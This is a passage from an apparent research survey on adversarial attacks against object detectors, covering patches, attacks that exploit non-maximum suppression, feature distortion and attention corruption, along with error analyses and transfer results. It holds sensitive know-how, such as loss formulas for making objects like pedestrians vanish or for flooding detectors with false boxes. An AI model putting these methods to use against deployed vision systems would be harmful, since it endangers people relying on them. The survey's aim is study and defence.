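Other researchers have extended this idea. U-DOS, which Winter and colleagues list among the vanishing attacks, also uses a universal perturbation to suppress detections, and Phantom Sponges uses one to add boxes.

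### Patches on objects and beside them

Like TOG's vanishing attack, a patch attack can aim to make the detector miss objects. A patch placed on an object changes the features the detector uses to score that object's boxes, and the scores fall below the threshold. Winter and colleagues describe patterns on clothing that hide people and patches on cars that hide the cars from drones. Some more recent patches look like natural images or artworks, which makes them less noticeable to people, but they are still meant to make the detector miss the object.

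Patches can also create false objects. Winter and colleagues cite an attack that uses a series of patches, each of which triggers the detection of a non-existent object of a different class. Adversarial Semantic Contours makes an object disappear without a compact patch, by changing a small number of pixels along the object's outline.

A patch's effect on the output can differ from its stated aim. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) counts a localisation attack as successful if no box of the correct class has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the object. Some of the patches tested met this condition by shifting the box, while others, including DPatch, removed every box of the correct class. TIDE would usually count the first result as a localisation error and the second as a missed object.

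Patch attacks now also target detectors that use more than one camera. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents CamoShift, a patch for detectors that combine visible and infrared images. CamoShift targets the consistency between the two images, which these detectors depend on. A patch computed on YOLOv8 also succeeded against two other detectors, in 91% and 59% of cases by the paper's strict measure of success.

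A patch can hide an object without touching it. Saha and colleagues (2019) placed patches outside the object's box and exploited the detector's reliance on spatial context, an attack that Winter and colleagues list as Contextual Adversarial Patches. This works because the backbone mixes information across the image, so the features inside an object's box depend on pixels well beyond its edges. Context usually helps detection, because a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than the same shape in the sky. But a patch in the surroundings can feed misleading information into the features of an untouched object, which may then receive a low objectness or class score.

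Context also includes the other objects in the scene. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, observe that detecting one object often depends on others. They used which objects occur together, and their usual positions and sizes, to make mislabelling attacks transfer better between detectors. Their success rates were up to 20 percentage points higher than earlier methods achieved. Because these attacks aimed to change labels, the result supports the importance of context but does not show that changing the surrounding objects can make one vanish. Contextual Adversarial Attack, a whole-image method in Winter and colleagues' survey, comes closer to showing this because it damages context to hide objects.

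Saha and colleagues also proposed training that limits a detector's use of context. The detector inevitably loses some useful information along with the misleading information.

### Attacks on non-maximum suppression

NMS follows a fixed rule with no learned parameters, and an attacker who controls the boxes and scores can exploit that rule. Three attacks exploit it with different results.

#### Daedalus: boxes too small to overlap

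Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, set out to stop NMS from deleting duplicate boxes. Their loss has two parts for each box of the attacked classes:

mean of [ (confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)² ]

Reducing the first part raises the boxes' confidence towards 1, so they pass the threshold. Reducing the second shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS keeps each one as a separate object.

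With an input of 416×416 pixels, YOLOv3's finest grid has 52×52 cells, so neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart. Two boxes of 32×32 pixels whose centres are 8 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.6, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of them. If the attack shrinks both to 8×8 pixels, they only touch, so their IoU is 0 and NMS keeps both. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image, so there are many potential false boxes.

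Wang and colleagues also tried to minimise the IoU of every pair of boxes directly, but this required more computation and worked less well. Across ten images, it took an average of 2,376 seconds per image, compared with 1,337 seconds for the version that only shrinks the boxes. When they required the attack to halve its initial loss, the pairwise version succeeded on four of the ten images and the shrinking version on all ten.

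The shrunken boxes cause false negatives as well as false positives. An 8×8 box inside a 32×32 object has an IoU of only 0.06. TIDE would count the box as a background error, even though it lies on the object, and would count the object as missed unless another box fitted it. An attack that fills the image with detections can therefore leave the detector with no correct ones.

In the experiments, at least 90% of the detected boxes were false even at the weakest attack setting, and the share reached 99.9% at stronger ones. AP fell to 0 in most settings. The attack is designed to give false boxes high confidence, so they rank above any remaining correct boxes and lower AP as much as possible. The experiments used samples of only 10 or 100 COCO images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the samples are large enough to establish the effect.

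Changing NMS's overlap threshold offers little protection, because no threshold deletes boxes that do not overlap. Soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, has the same weakness. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the share of false boxes reached 100% at all but the weakest settings.

Daedalus perturbations transferred poorly between detectors with different backbones. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a perturbation on YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together, and it disrupted all three. They argued that an attacker could often guess the target well enough for this to work, because 1,561 of 1,696 object detection projects surveyed on GitHub used one of seven popular models.

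#### Phantom Sponges: false boxes that cost time

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) uses false boxes to slow the detector down while keeping most of the real detections. The false boxes slow NMS, which takes longer when more boxes pass the confidence threshold. An attack cannot slow the network itself, because YOLO performs the same number of network calculations for every image of a given size.

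The worst case occurs when none of these boxes overlap enough for NMS to delete any. The algorithm keeps the best of n boxes and compares it with the other n − 1, keeps the next and compares it with n − 2, and so on:

comparisons = (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2

Doubling the number of boxes therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. For 19,200 boxes, the total is about 184 million. Shapira and colleagues describe the growth as factorial, which would be much faster, but the steps they set out give quadratic growth.

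The universal perturbation minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first raises the confidence of boxes below the threshold. The second, as in Daedalus, shrinks the boxes that have passed it, so that they overlap less and leave room for more boxes. The third preserves the original detections by measuring how well the boxes in the attacked output match those in the clean output. Because the reference is the detector's own output, the attacker needs no annotated images.

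Adding boxes conflicts with preserving the real ones. When Shapira and colleagues gave no weight to preservation, 19,200 candidate boxes reached NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With weights of 0.3 on preservation and 0.7 on adding boxes, about 13,800 candidates reached NMS and the detector still found 56% of the objects. When they put too much weight on preservation, the attack added no boxes.

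The pattern of false boxes also depended on where objects usually are. In driving images, the false boxes were mostly towards the sides, over sky, road and pavement, with few in the centre. At the setting Shapira and colleagues chose for their headline result, processing took 45% longer and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate video experiment, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second, so each frame took two and a half times as long.

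Phantom Sponges can be much harder to notice from AP than Daedalus. Its confidence loss stops acting on a box once the box passes the confidence threshold, whereas Daedalus keeps pushing the confidence towards 1. Many phantom boxes should therefore rank below the real detections, where they barely affect AP. The longer processing time and the number of boxes are clearer signs of the attack.

#### ShiftAttack: the worse box wins

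ShiftAttack needs no additional boxes. According to Winter and colleagues, it finds candidate boxes with a low IoU and raises their confidence above that of better-placed ones. NMS then keeps the badly placed box and deletes the better one. The attack deliberately causes the failure that Miller and colleagues call classifier calibration.

Suppose an object is 100 pixels wide, and two candidate boxes of the same size lie 25 and 43 pixels too far to the right. Their IoUs with the object are 0.60 and 0.40. Their IoU with each other is 0.69, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the one with the higher confidence. If the detector gives the better box a confidence of 0.8 and the worse one 0.7, NMS keeps the better box, and the object counts as found at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If an attack raises the worse box's confidence to 0.85, NMS keeps that box instead and the object counts as missed,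 although neither box has moved.

That reversal causes two errors. The object has no correct box, which is a false negative, and the remaining box is a false positive. TIDE records them as one localisation error, because moving the remaining box onto the object would fix both. ShiftAttack's success rate counts objects that have no correct box but do have a false box of the same class that still overlaps them enough.

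The two candidates must overlap enough for NMS to remove one of them. If the worse box lay 43 pixels to the left, its IoU with the better box would be 0.19. NMS would then keep both, and the attack would add a false positive without removing the correct detection. ShiftAttack thus depends on the candidates that the detector already produces around an object, and most one-stage and two-stage detectors produce many, densely placed.

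*NumbOD* (2024) shifts and compresses predicted boxes more directly than earlier attacks, and also changes their labels. It doesn't rely on NMS or region proposals.

### Distorted features and mixed errors

An attack on the backbone changes the information every later stage receives. It gives the attacker less control over the resulting errors, but the perturbation is more likely to work on other detectors, since many use the same backbone or a similar one.

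Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), took this route with an attack called OSFD. It builds on the observation that a detector's backbone responds strongly where there are objects and hardly at all elsewhere. OSFD weakens the strong responses on the objects and strengthens responses around them. In simplified form, it maximises

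mean of [ F(T(x′)) − k · F(x) ]²

where F(x) stands for the backbone's features of the clean image and T is a slight random rotation or resizing followed by a blur. Ding and colleagues set k to 3.

The same formula can weaken some features and strengthen others. Suppose the clean response at the centre of an object is 10, so the reference value is 3 × 10 = 30. The response in the attacked image also starts near 10, and the quickest way to move it further from 30 is to lower it. Just outside the object, the clean response and the reference are both 0. If the rotation has moved part of the object's response there, the attacked image may have a value of 2, and moving it further from 0 means raising it. The backbone then responds less to the object and more to its surroundings.

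This second effect requires the random transformations. Without them, the loss suppresses all the features. When Ding and colleagues computed the attack on Faster R-CNN with a budget of 5/255 and applied it to seven other detectors, the detectors' mean AP was 19.5 without the transformations and 3.9 with them.

The errors depend on the object's size. A small object often corresponds to a single region of strong response, so OSFD tends to remove its box and create new ones around it. In a large object, the strong response may cover only one part, such as a head, while the weaker responses nearby belong to other parts of the same object. OSFD then tends to break one large box into several smaller ones. TIDE would count these fragments as localisation or background errors, depending on their overlap with the object, and would count the object as a false negative if no fragment fits it well enough.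 These descriptions come from example images, not from counts of each error.

The mix of missed objects and false detections can also change when an attack transfers to another detector, so the same attack can look like fabrication on one detector and vanishing on another. Ding and colleagues saw lost objects with many boxes around them on the detector used to compute the perturbation. In their examples, the objects still disappeared on other detectors, but the extra boxes did not always appear.

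#### AFOG and transformer-based detectors

In 2025, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented AFOG, which stands for Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient. The attack increases the box and classification losses together, relative to the detector's own output on the clean image. It differs from earlier loss-based attacks in how it distributes the perturbation:

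x′ = clip( x + A · P )

P is the perturbation and A is an attention map that multiplies it pixel by pixel. A starts at 1 everywhere, so all pixels initially have equal weight. AFOG updates both at every step using the gradient of the loss, which strengthens the perturbation where it has the most effect. The clipping still limits the change at every pixel, to about 8/255 in the experiments.

The map is part of the attack and separate from a transformer's attention layers, so AFOG also works on detectors without attention layers. In early steps, the map tends to concentrate on the main objects. Later it spreads to their surroundings and sometimes to places with no obvious relevance, such as the sky above a boat. This agrees with the context patches, which also affect an object through pixels outside it. Across the transformer-based detectors, the attack was on average 15.1% more effective with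 the map than without it.

The basic version of AFOG raises both losses without specifying a particular wrong output, so an object may disappear, change its class or receive a misplaced box. In one failed attack, the map concentrated on a distant person at the side of the image. The detector reported many false objects there but still detected the main subject correctly. Yahn and colleagues found that the attack most often failed in this way, with the central subject still detected.

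Yahn and colleagues also examined DETR's attention layers during the attack. In a clean image of an elephant, a point on its body was strongly linked to the rest of the animal, but by the eighth step of the attack that link had disappeared. In two images where the attack failed, the corresponding links remained. They call this loss catastrophic forgetting, although the detector's parameters do not change, so it would still recognise the clean elephant. The examples suggest that the attack works by breaking up the representation of whole objects, but a handful of images cannot establish whether the broken links cause the errors or accompany them.

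Two variants of AFOG each aim at one kind of error. AFOG-V, like TOG's vanishing attack, uses an empty list of objects as the target. AFOG-F, the fabrication version, takes the detector's clean output without the usual confidence threshold. This gives a large set of boxes, many of them wrong, and the attack treats them all as real objects with a score of 1. It then changes the image so that the detector reports them with high confidence. AFOG-F therefore starts from specific false boxes that the detector has already proposed with low confidence, whereas TOG raises background scores in general.

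### What changes without NMS

DETR and many of its descendants have no NMS step, and their design closes some of these routes while leaving others open:

| Route | With NMS | In the original DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking boxes (Daedalus) | NMS fails to delete the extra boxes | No deletion to avoid, and at most one box per query |
| Flooding the detector (Phantom Sponges) | More boxes take longer to compare | No comparisons, so this delay disappears |
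| Promoting a worse box (ShiftAttack) | NMS deletes the better box | The better box stays in the output |
| Lowering or raising scores (TOG, AFOG) | Boxes fall below or rise above the threshold | Same effect, through the "no object" class |
| Distorting features (OSFD) | Mixed errors | Mixed errors |

The first three rows are inferred from how the detectors work and still need experimental confirmation, while the other two are based on measurements. Yahn and colleagues reduced the AP of a DETR model from 42.1 to 4.5 with AFOG-V, which aims to make objects vanish, and to 9.8 with AFOG-F, which aims to fabricate them. DETR has no NMS, so neither attack relied on exploiting it. Ding and colleagues computed OSFD perturbations on Faster R-CNN that reduced DETR's AP from 62.3 to 0.4 on their sample of images.

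Removing NMS can also make a detector more vulnerable to duplicate detections. DETR learns to report each object once, but it has no step that deletes duplicates if an attack disturbs this behaviour. Several queries could then report the same object, and all but one of the boxes would be false positives. An attack can also still misplace boxes by changing the regression output, even though ShiftAttack's reversal is no longer possible.

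A transformer-based detector can still use the NMS rule that Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and ShiftAttack exploit. DETA, one of the twelve transformer-based detectors in Yahn and colleagues' experiments, reintroduced NMS.

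## Which errors attacks cause in measurements

Few researchers have measured what types of error result from attacks. In the most direct breakdown, the errors were mainly false negatives and background errors. In other tests, one attack mostly changed labels, and another reduced the detector's score for locating objects to almost zero, even though many objects still had a correct box. The mix of errors depends on both the attack and the detector.

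### COCO's breakdown before and after an attack

Li and colleagues trained three detectors (Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR) to resist attacks, then ran COCO's analysis tool on their output for COCO images, both clean and under a white-box attack. The attack had a budget of 4/255 and raised only the classification term of the loss. It still cut the detectors' AP50 by almost half. In all three, it mainly caused false negatives and background errors.

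Trained detectors are easier to diagnose in this way. The same attack reduces the AP50 of undefended versions to 1.4 or less, which leaves so few correct detections that a breakdown of the errors would be of little use. But training changes a detector, so an undefended one may make these errors in different proportions.

The paper presents the breakdown as a set of curves, and its caption mixes up C50 and C75. The area between these two is the AP that the detector loses through slightly misplaced boxes, those with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75. Subtracting AP75 from AP50 in the paper's results gives its size in AP points:

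| Detector | Clean images | Attack on the classification term | Attack on the box term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.7 | 10.4 | 23.5 |
| FCOS | 14.2 | 9.3 | 16.4 |
| DN-DETR | 15.7 | 10.6 | 18.8 |

Under the classification attack, slightly misplaced boxes account for fewer lost points than without it because fewer detections remain. For Faster R-CNN, the points lost to all the errors that COCO's tool removes after C50 (badly placed boxes, wrong labels, background errors and false negatives) rose from 50.7 to 74.5.

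The box attack had the opposite effect on slight misplacement, increasing it in all three detectors. It did less damage overall. Faster R-CNN's AP50 fell from 49.3 to 40.5 under the box attack and to 25.5 under the classification attack. The finding about false negatives and background errors therefore applies to the classification attack, the more damaging of the two, but may not apply to every attack on the same detectors.

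The choice of loss also helps to explain the finding. In these detectors, the classification term covers candidates on both objects and background. An attack that raises this term lowers the score of the correct class on an object, which can cause a false negative, and raises the scores of object classes on background, which can cause a false detection.

### Why the breakdown does not settle how many objects vanish

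The false-negative step of COCO's tool includes mislabelled objects as well as missed ones. An attack on the classification term can easily change labels, so some of the false negatives that Li and colleagues found may be objects that the detector located correctly but gave the wrong class.

Another difficulty is that the order of the corrections greatly inflates the last error type, as *Differences in Detection* (2026) also notes. COCO's tool corrects background errors second to last and false negatives last, and these two types grew most.

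Comparing the breakdown before and after the attack does not remove this bias. Suppose a detector finds a share r of the objects, its precision is p at every level of recall, and all its false boxes are on background. Then

AP = p · r

Removing the background errors raises AP to r, and forgiving the false negatives raises it to 1. The tool therefore attributes r · (1 − p) to background and 1 − r to false negatives. If an attack lowers both p and r from 0.8 to 0.4, the two areas change as follows:

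| | Before the attack | After the attack | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining AP | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| Background errors | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| False negatives | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Precision and recall fell by the same amount, yet false negatives appear to have grown five times as much as background errors. Correcting the false negatives first would reverse this result. The growth in background errors that Li and colleagues report is therefore harder to dismiss, because the order in which the tool corrects errors makes that growth look smaller in this comparison. Their example images also show the attacked detector mistaking background for objects.

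Any such analysis needs a baseline on clean images, because the same errors can dominate without an attack. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) applied TIDE to a detector for drone images, which contain many small objects. On clean images, missed objects lowered the detector's AP50 by 10.2 points and background errors lowered it by 6.4, more than any other error type.

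TIDE would avoid both problems with COCO's tool, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a TIDE breakdown of detectors under attack. The closest substitute is a pair of scores from Winter and colleagues, AP_loc for finding objects and the classification success ratio (CSR) for finding them with the right label. They drew on TIDE for these scores and write that nobody had applied them to adversarial attacks before.

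### Wrong labels and false boxes in four attacks

Winter and colleagues took detectors trained on COCO and tested them on VOC2007, whose classes also occur in COCO. They counted a box as well placed from an IoU of 0.5. On YOLOv3, four attacks lowered the scores by the following percentages of their clean values:

| Attack | Aim | AP_loc | CSR | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Mislabelling | 19.5 | 51.0 | 74.5 |
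| CAA | Mislabelling | 52.1 | 67.8 | 92.1 |
| OSFD | Random output | 93.5 | 70.2 | 91.3 |
| Phantom Sponges | Fabrication | 10.1 | 11.4 | 16.0 |

EBAD computes its perturbation from several detectors and uses the target's loss to adjust the influence of each. CAA is the context-based attack by Cai and colleagues. All four attacks had access to YOLOv3 when computing their perturbations, so these are not transfer results.

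CAA and OSFD reduced AP by almost the same amount, but AP_loc fell by about half under CAA and by more than 90% under OSFD, so AP alone would not show the difference between the attacks.

EBAD mostly changed labels. AP_loc fell from 79.6 to about 64, and CSR from 85.8 to about 42. AP cannot be higher than recall, so at least 64% of the objects still had a well-placed box of some class. Only 42% had the right class on their most confident well-placed box. So the detector found at least 22% of the objects but gave them the wrong label.

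CAA is also designed to change labels, but it did more damage to AP_loc. Winter and colleagues attribute this to its changes to the context of objects, which can cause spurious detections.

#### Inferring false boxes from two scores

Under OSFD, AP_loc fell to about 5.2 and CSR to about 25.6. Missed objects lower both scores, but false boxes on background can lower AP_loc without affecting CSR. A much larger fall in AP_loc than in CSR therefore suggests that the detector produces many false boxes.

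The two scores even give a rough limit. Since about 25.6% of the objects still had a well-placed box with the right label, the recall behind AP_loc was at least 0.256. Dividing AP_loc by this recall shows that the mean precision over the range of recall that the detector reached was at most

0.052 / 0.256 ≈ 0.20

A precision of 0.20 means four false boxes for every correct one. The same calculation gives a precision limit of 0.93 on clean images and less than 0.09 for Faster R-CNN under an OSFD attack computed on that detector.

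This is an inference from the scores, not a count of boxes, and it does not show where the false boxes are. Some may cover only fragments of large objects. Others may be duplicates only because AP_loc merges the classes, so a car with both a "car" box and a "truck" box has one box too many. Still, OSFD clearly caused both kinds of error. Besides adding false boxes, it raised the share of objects without a correctly labelled top box from 14% to 74%.

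The mix of errors changed when OSFD's perturbations were transferred to other detectors. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's AP_loc by 70.0% and its CSR by 42.8%, so mean precision was at most 0.49. With perturbations from Mask R-CNN, the upper limit was 0.84, so the scores are no longer clear evidence of many false boxes. This fits the example images by Ding and colleagues, in which the extra boxes did not always appear on other detectors. However, perturbations from YOLOv3 gave an upper limit of only 0.13 on Faster R-CNN, so transfer does not always weaken the evidence for false boxes.

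#### Errors that the scores hardly register

The calculation fails for Phantom Sponges, the attack designed to add boxes. AP_loc and CSR fell by similar amounts under this attack, and the limit on mean precision is 0.94, about the same as on clean images. Many of the added boxes probably rank too low to affect AP_loc. A small fall in AP_loc is therefore weak evidence that a detector reports few false objects.

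The benchmark also lacks vanishing attacks, which aim to hide objects, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with available code. Its results can show that mislabelling and false boxes matter, but not how often vanishing attacks succeed.

The four attacks also did not change the images equally, because their stated budgets are not comparable. OSFD had the smallest maximum change per pixel, but its changes were not the least visible. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people, with higher scores meaning a more visible difference. OSFD scored 0.19, while a weaker version of EBAD with a limit of 10 scored 0.11. The table is therefore better evidence of the kind of error each attack causes than of which attack is strongest for a given amount of change.

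Some researchers have counted errors directly and found that attacks mostly add predictions. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) attacked RT-DETR, a fast descendant of DETR, without access to its parameters. The attacks altered parts of COCO images by blurring, noise, shifting or changing pixel values, each in two settings. Across these eight combinations, they added a prediction in 253 to 428 cases, changed one in 24 to 137 and removed one in 8 to 18.

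These counts and the COCO breakdown by Li and colleagues measure different things, so their apparent disagreement is not necessarily a contradiction. In *Out-of-the-box*, a new prediction counts as a success even if it would barely lower AP, while the COCO breakdown weights each error by its effect on AP. The attacks also differ, since one uses the gradient of the classification loss and the others work without gradients.

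### One attack family, several aims

Comparing attacks with different designs makes it hard to isolate the effect of the aim. The TOG family allows a closer comparison, because its variants use similar updates to cause different errors. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented three variants and ran each for ten steps on COCO with a budget of 10/255. Winter and colleagues tested five variants on YOLOv3, using VOC2007. They computed the perturbations on the version of YOLOv3 that accompanies TOG, then applied them to that version and to another from the MMDetection software library. The AP scores were:

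| TOG variant | Faster R-CNN (Nguyen and colleagues) | YOLOv3 (Nguyen and colleagues) | TOG's own YOLOv3 (Winter and colleagues) | MMDetection's YOLOv3 (Winter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1 | 52.8 | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Untargeted | 25.8 | 21.7 | 1.9 | 59.5 |
| Vanishing | 40.2 | 32.1 | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Fabrication | 45.0 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | Not tested | Not tested | 20.5 | 70.2 |
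| Mislabelling, least likely class | Not tested | Not tested | 16.4 | 69.7 |

The untargeted attack did the most damage in every column, and vanishing lowered AP more than fabrication did. For Faster R-CNN, the untargeted attack reduced AP by 55.6%, vanishing by 30.8% and fabrication by 22.5%. The fabrication figure is the drop from Faster R-CNN's clean AP of 58.1 to 45.0. Nguyen and colleagues print 14.8%, which matches a drop to 45.0 from YOLOv3's clean AP of 52.8.

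The untargeted attack's advantage is plausible because it can raise every term of the loss at once, while a targeted attack gives up some of that freedom to produce a particular error. An attacker who wants a pedestrian to go undetected may still prefer the vanishing variant, even though it reduces AP less.

The gap between vanishing and fabrication does not show that inventing objects is harder, because fabrication can add many low-ranked boxes without lowering AP much, and TOG's version also raises the scores of real objects. Nguyen and colleagues caution that not every attack aims to reduce AP.

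The damage also depends on the number of attack steps. With a single step, the vanishing attack was the most damaging of the three, reducing AP by 22.9% for Faster R-CNN and 24.4% for YOLOv3, compared with 16.9% and 14.8% for the untargeted attack. Increasing the number of steps from one to ten roughly doubled the effect of fabrication on both detectors but increased the effect of vanishing by only about a third on Faster R-CNN and 60% on YOLOv3. This is consistent with the objectness loss having a small initial gradient for background candidates. A test with few steps may therefore underestimate fabrication more than vanishing.

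#### The same architecture with different parameters

The last two columns of the table show how much the effect depends on the exact detector, even between two implementations of YOLOv3. The untargeted attack reduced the AP of TOG's own version by 98%, but that of the MMDetection version by only 22%. The vanishing attack reduced AP by 78% and 12% respectively, and the fabrication attack by 53% and 10%. Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their main benchmark because it transferred so poorly.

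Even resizing an image can remove most of an attack's effect. Winter and colleagues attacked DETR with AFOG, an attack by Yahn and colleagues that resizes each image before perturbing it. DETR's AP was 13.2 on the attacked images at that size. When Winter and colleagues resized them to their original dimensions, AP rose to 66.6, compared with 80.3 on clean images.

These results limit what we can conclude from a white-box comparison about attacks on deployed systems. A vanishing attack may hide most objects from one detector but few from another of the same design, so the error measured in a laboratory test depends on the particular detector as well as the attack.

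### Transfer to other architectures

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks, the older type of image network, to transformers. Their figures support a narrower conclusion. OSFD was by far the strongest attack in their transfer tests, and it reduced AP by the following percentages:

| Target | Backbone | Computed on YOLOv3 | Computed on Faster R-CNN | Computed on Mask R-CNN |
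|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 (white-box) |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Swin is a family of transformer backbones, and Swin-L is a larger model than Swin-T. YOLOX is a more recent one-stage detector than YOLOv3.

OSFD transferred to both DETR, which detects objects with a transformer, and Mask R-CNN, which uses a transformer backbone in this test. Only DINO, which combines the two, was robust. The other three attacks reduced its AP by less than 5%. DINO also has the largest backbone of the Swin models, so the comparison cannot show whether its robustness comes from the combination or from the backbone's size.

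The paper's text gives DINO's largest loss under OSFD as 27.3%, but its results include a loss of 40.2% when the perturbation came from Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN was the only source detector with a Swin backbone, which suggests that DINO resisted the other perturbations partly because their source detectors differed more from it. As with YOLOv3, the errors suggest additional false boxes, since the Mask R-CNN perturbation reduced DINO's AP_loc by 43.4% but its CSR by only 18.5%.

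Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trend with EBAD. They computed perturbations on four older detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD) and applied them to more than 20 others. As a control, they added random noise with the same maximum change. The reductions in AP included these:

| Target | EBAD, four source detectors (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 23.3 | 5.3 |
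| DETR with ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| GLIP with Swin-L | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Grounding DINO with Swin-B | 6.1 | 2.5 |

RTMDet is a newer one-stage detector, while GLIP and Grounding DINO learn from both images and text. The newer detectors lost less AP, but they were also less sensitive to random noise. DETR, a transformer-based detector, lost about as much as Faster R-CNN. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer architectures and larger training sets may both help detectors resist attacks.

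Li and colleagues reported that attacks consistently transfer better between detectors that share a backbone, but Nguyen and colleagues did not find this consistency. In their tests, an EBAD attack computed on Faster R-CNN reduced the AP of RetinaNet by 19.1% but that of FCOS by only 6.6%, although all three detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone. A perturbation computed on YOLOv3, which has a different backbone, reduced the AP of FCOS by about the same amount.

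Differences between the experiments could explain this. Li and colleagues attacked detectors they had trained to resist attacks, and raised the classification loss directly. Nguyen and colleagues used undefended detectors, a mislabelling attack and a sample of 500 images. Many of their reductions were close to those from random noise, so a backbone effect would be hard to detect.

### Resistance to transfer is not white-box robustness

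A detector can do well in a transfer test simply because its weaknesses differ from those of the attacker's source detector. Nguyen and colleagues found an example in a version of YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone. The EBAD attack reduced this detector's AP by 43.4% when computed on the detector itself, the largest white-box loss among seven detectors. When computed on the other six, the attack reduced this detector's AP by an average of only 4.4%, the smallest transfer loss.

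A weak white-box attack can be just as misleading. DETR lost only 8.0% of its AP when EBAD had direct access to it, little more than the 5.5% it lost to random noise on the full set of images. The vanishing version of AFOG removed nearly all of a DETR model's AP, so the small loss under EBAD is probably due more to a weak attack than to DETR's robustness.

The benchmark by Winter and colleagues tested DINO only against attacks made on other detectors, which they acknowledge partly explains its good results. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked a version of DINO with a Swin-L backbone directly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, ten attack steps reduced its AP on COCO from 56.8 to 1.4. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison reduced it to 7.3.

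Their attack targets the encoder, the part of DETR and its descendants that combines information from different places in the image. For each position, the encoder computes attention weights that determine how much information to take from other positions. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the clean image and selects the positions inside the detected boxes.
2. It records the raw attention scores at these positions and creates a corrupted version of them, for example by making all scores equal, reversing their order or shuffling them.
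3. It changes the image step by step until the detector's scores come as close as possible to the corrupted version.

The attack reduced DETR's AP from 42.1 to 0.97 without using the detection loss or checking the output while it ran. All four kinds of corruption that Jayasundara and colleagues tried brought AP below 3. In DINO, each position takes information from only a few learned locations instead of the whole image, but the attack can corrupt the weights on those locations in the same way.

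DINO's resistance in the benchmark therefore did not come from general robustness to small perturbations. It still helps against an attacker who has access only to older detectors, but much less against one who can obtain DINO's parameters. Jayasundara and colleagues also report that their perturbations transferred better than earlier attacks between DETR and a version of DINO when both used a ResNet-50 backbone. An AP near 1 could mean either that the detector missed the objects or that it ranked false boxes above them.

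## Why small objects fail more often

Detectors find few small objects under attack, partly because they find fewer small objects than large ones even in ordinary images. But in most of the available measurements, small objects also lose a larger share of their original score than large ones do. It is unclear how much of this extra loss is specific to attacks, because any change to the image, including random noise, may affect the detection of small objects more.

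In an early study, *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang trained detectors on attacked images and found that two categories remained difficult, images with small objects and images with objects that had a confusing appearance. They suggested that solving the small-object problem might require better architectures.

### Losses at each size in trained detectors

Only the adversarially trained detectors of Li and colleagues kept enough accuracy under attack to allow a comparison between sizes, since the undefended ones fell to an AP of between 0 and 1.1 at every size. The attack on the classification term changed the trained detectors' AP as follows, with the relative loss in brackets:

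| Detector | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 → 5.6 (63%) | 32.4 → 14.9 (54%) | 40.7 → 22.2 (45%) |
| FCOS | 16.4 → 6.4 (61%) | 33.2 → 16.0 (52%) | 40.8 → 22.4 (45%) |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 → 5.3 (58%) | 34.1 → 17.7 (48%) | 49.6 → 26.7 (46%) |

All three detectors lost more points on large objects than on small ones. Faster R-CNN lost 18.5 points on large objects and 9.4 on small ones, FCOS lost 18.4 and 10.0, and DN-DETR lost 22.9 and 7.2. However, all three lost a larger fraction of their original score on small objects.

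Relative loss is the fairer comparison here, because a detector that starts at 15.0 cannot lose 18.5 points. In the simplified formula AP = p · r, an attack that halves both precision and recall removes 75% of the score from any starting level. Faster R-CNN would then lose 11 points on small objects and 31 on large ones, even though the attack affected both equally. Measured by relative loss, the actual attack did more damage to small objects.

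Li and colleagues instead conclude that robustness at a given object size depends on clean accuracy at that size, because the scores at each size follow a similar trend before and after the attack. This holds for the order of the scores. Every detector did best on large objects and worst on small ones, with and without the attack, and the detector with the highest clean score on small objects also had the highest attacked score on them.

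Their data also allow a rough comparison between small and medium objects at similar clean accuracy. One FCOS model with a stronger backbone fell from 21.2 to 9.0 on small objects, keeping 42% of its score. A less robust FCOS model fell from 24.3 to 11.0 on medium objects, keeping 45%. The two shares are close, as Li and colleagues' explanation would predict. But the stronger backbone should help at every size, so a real weakness on small objects may not show up in this comparison.

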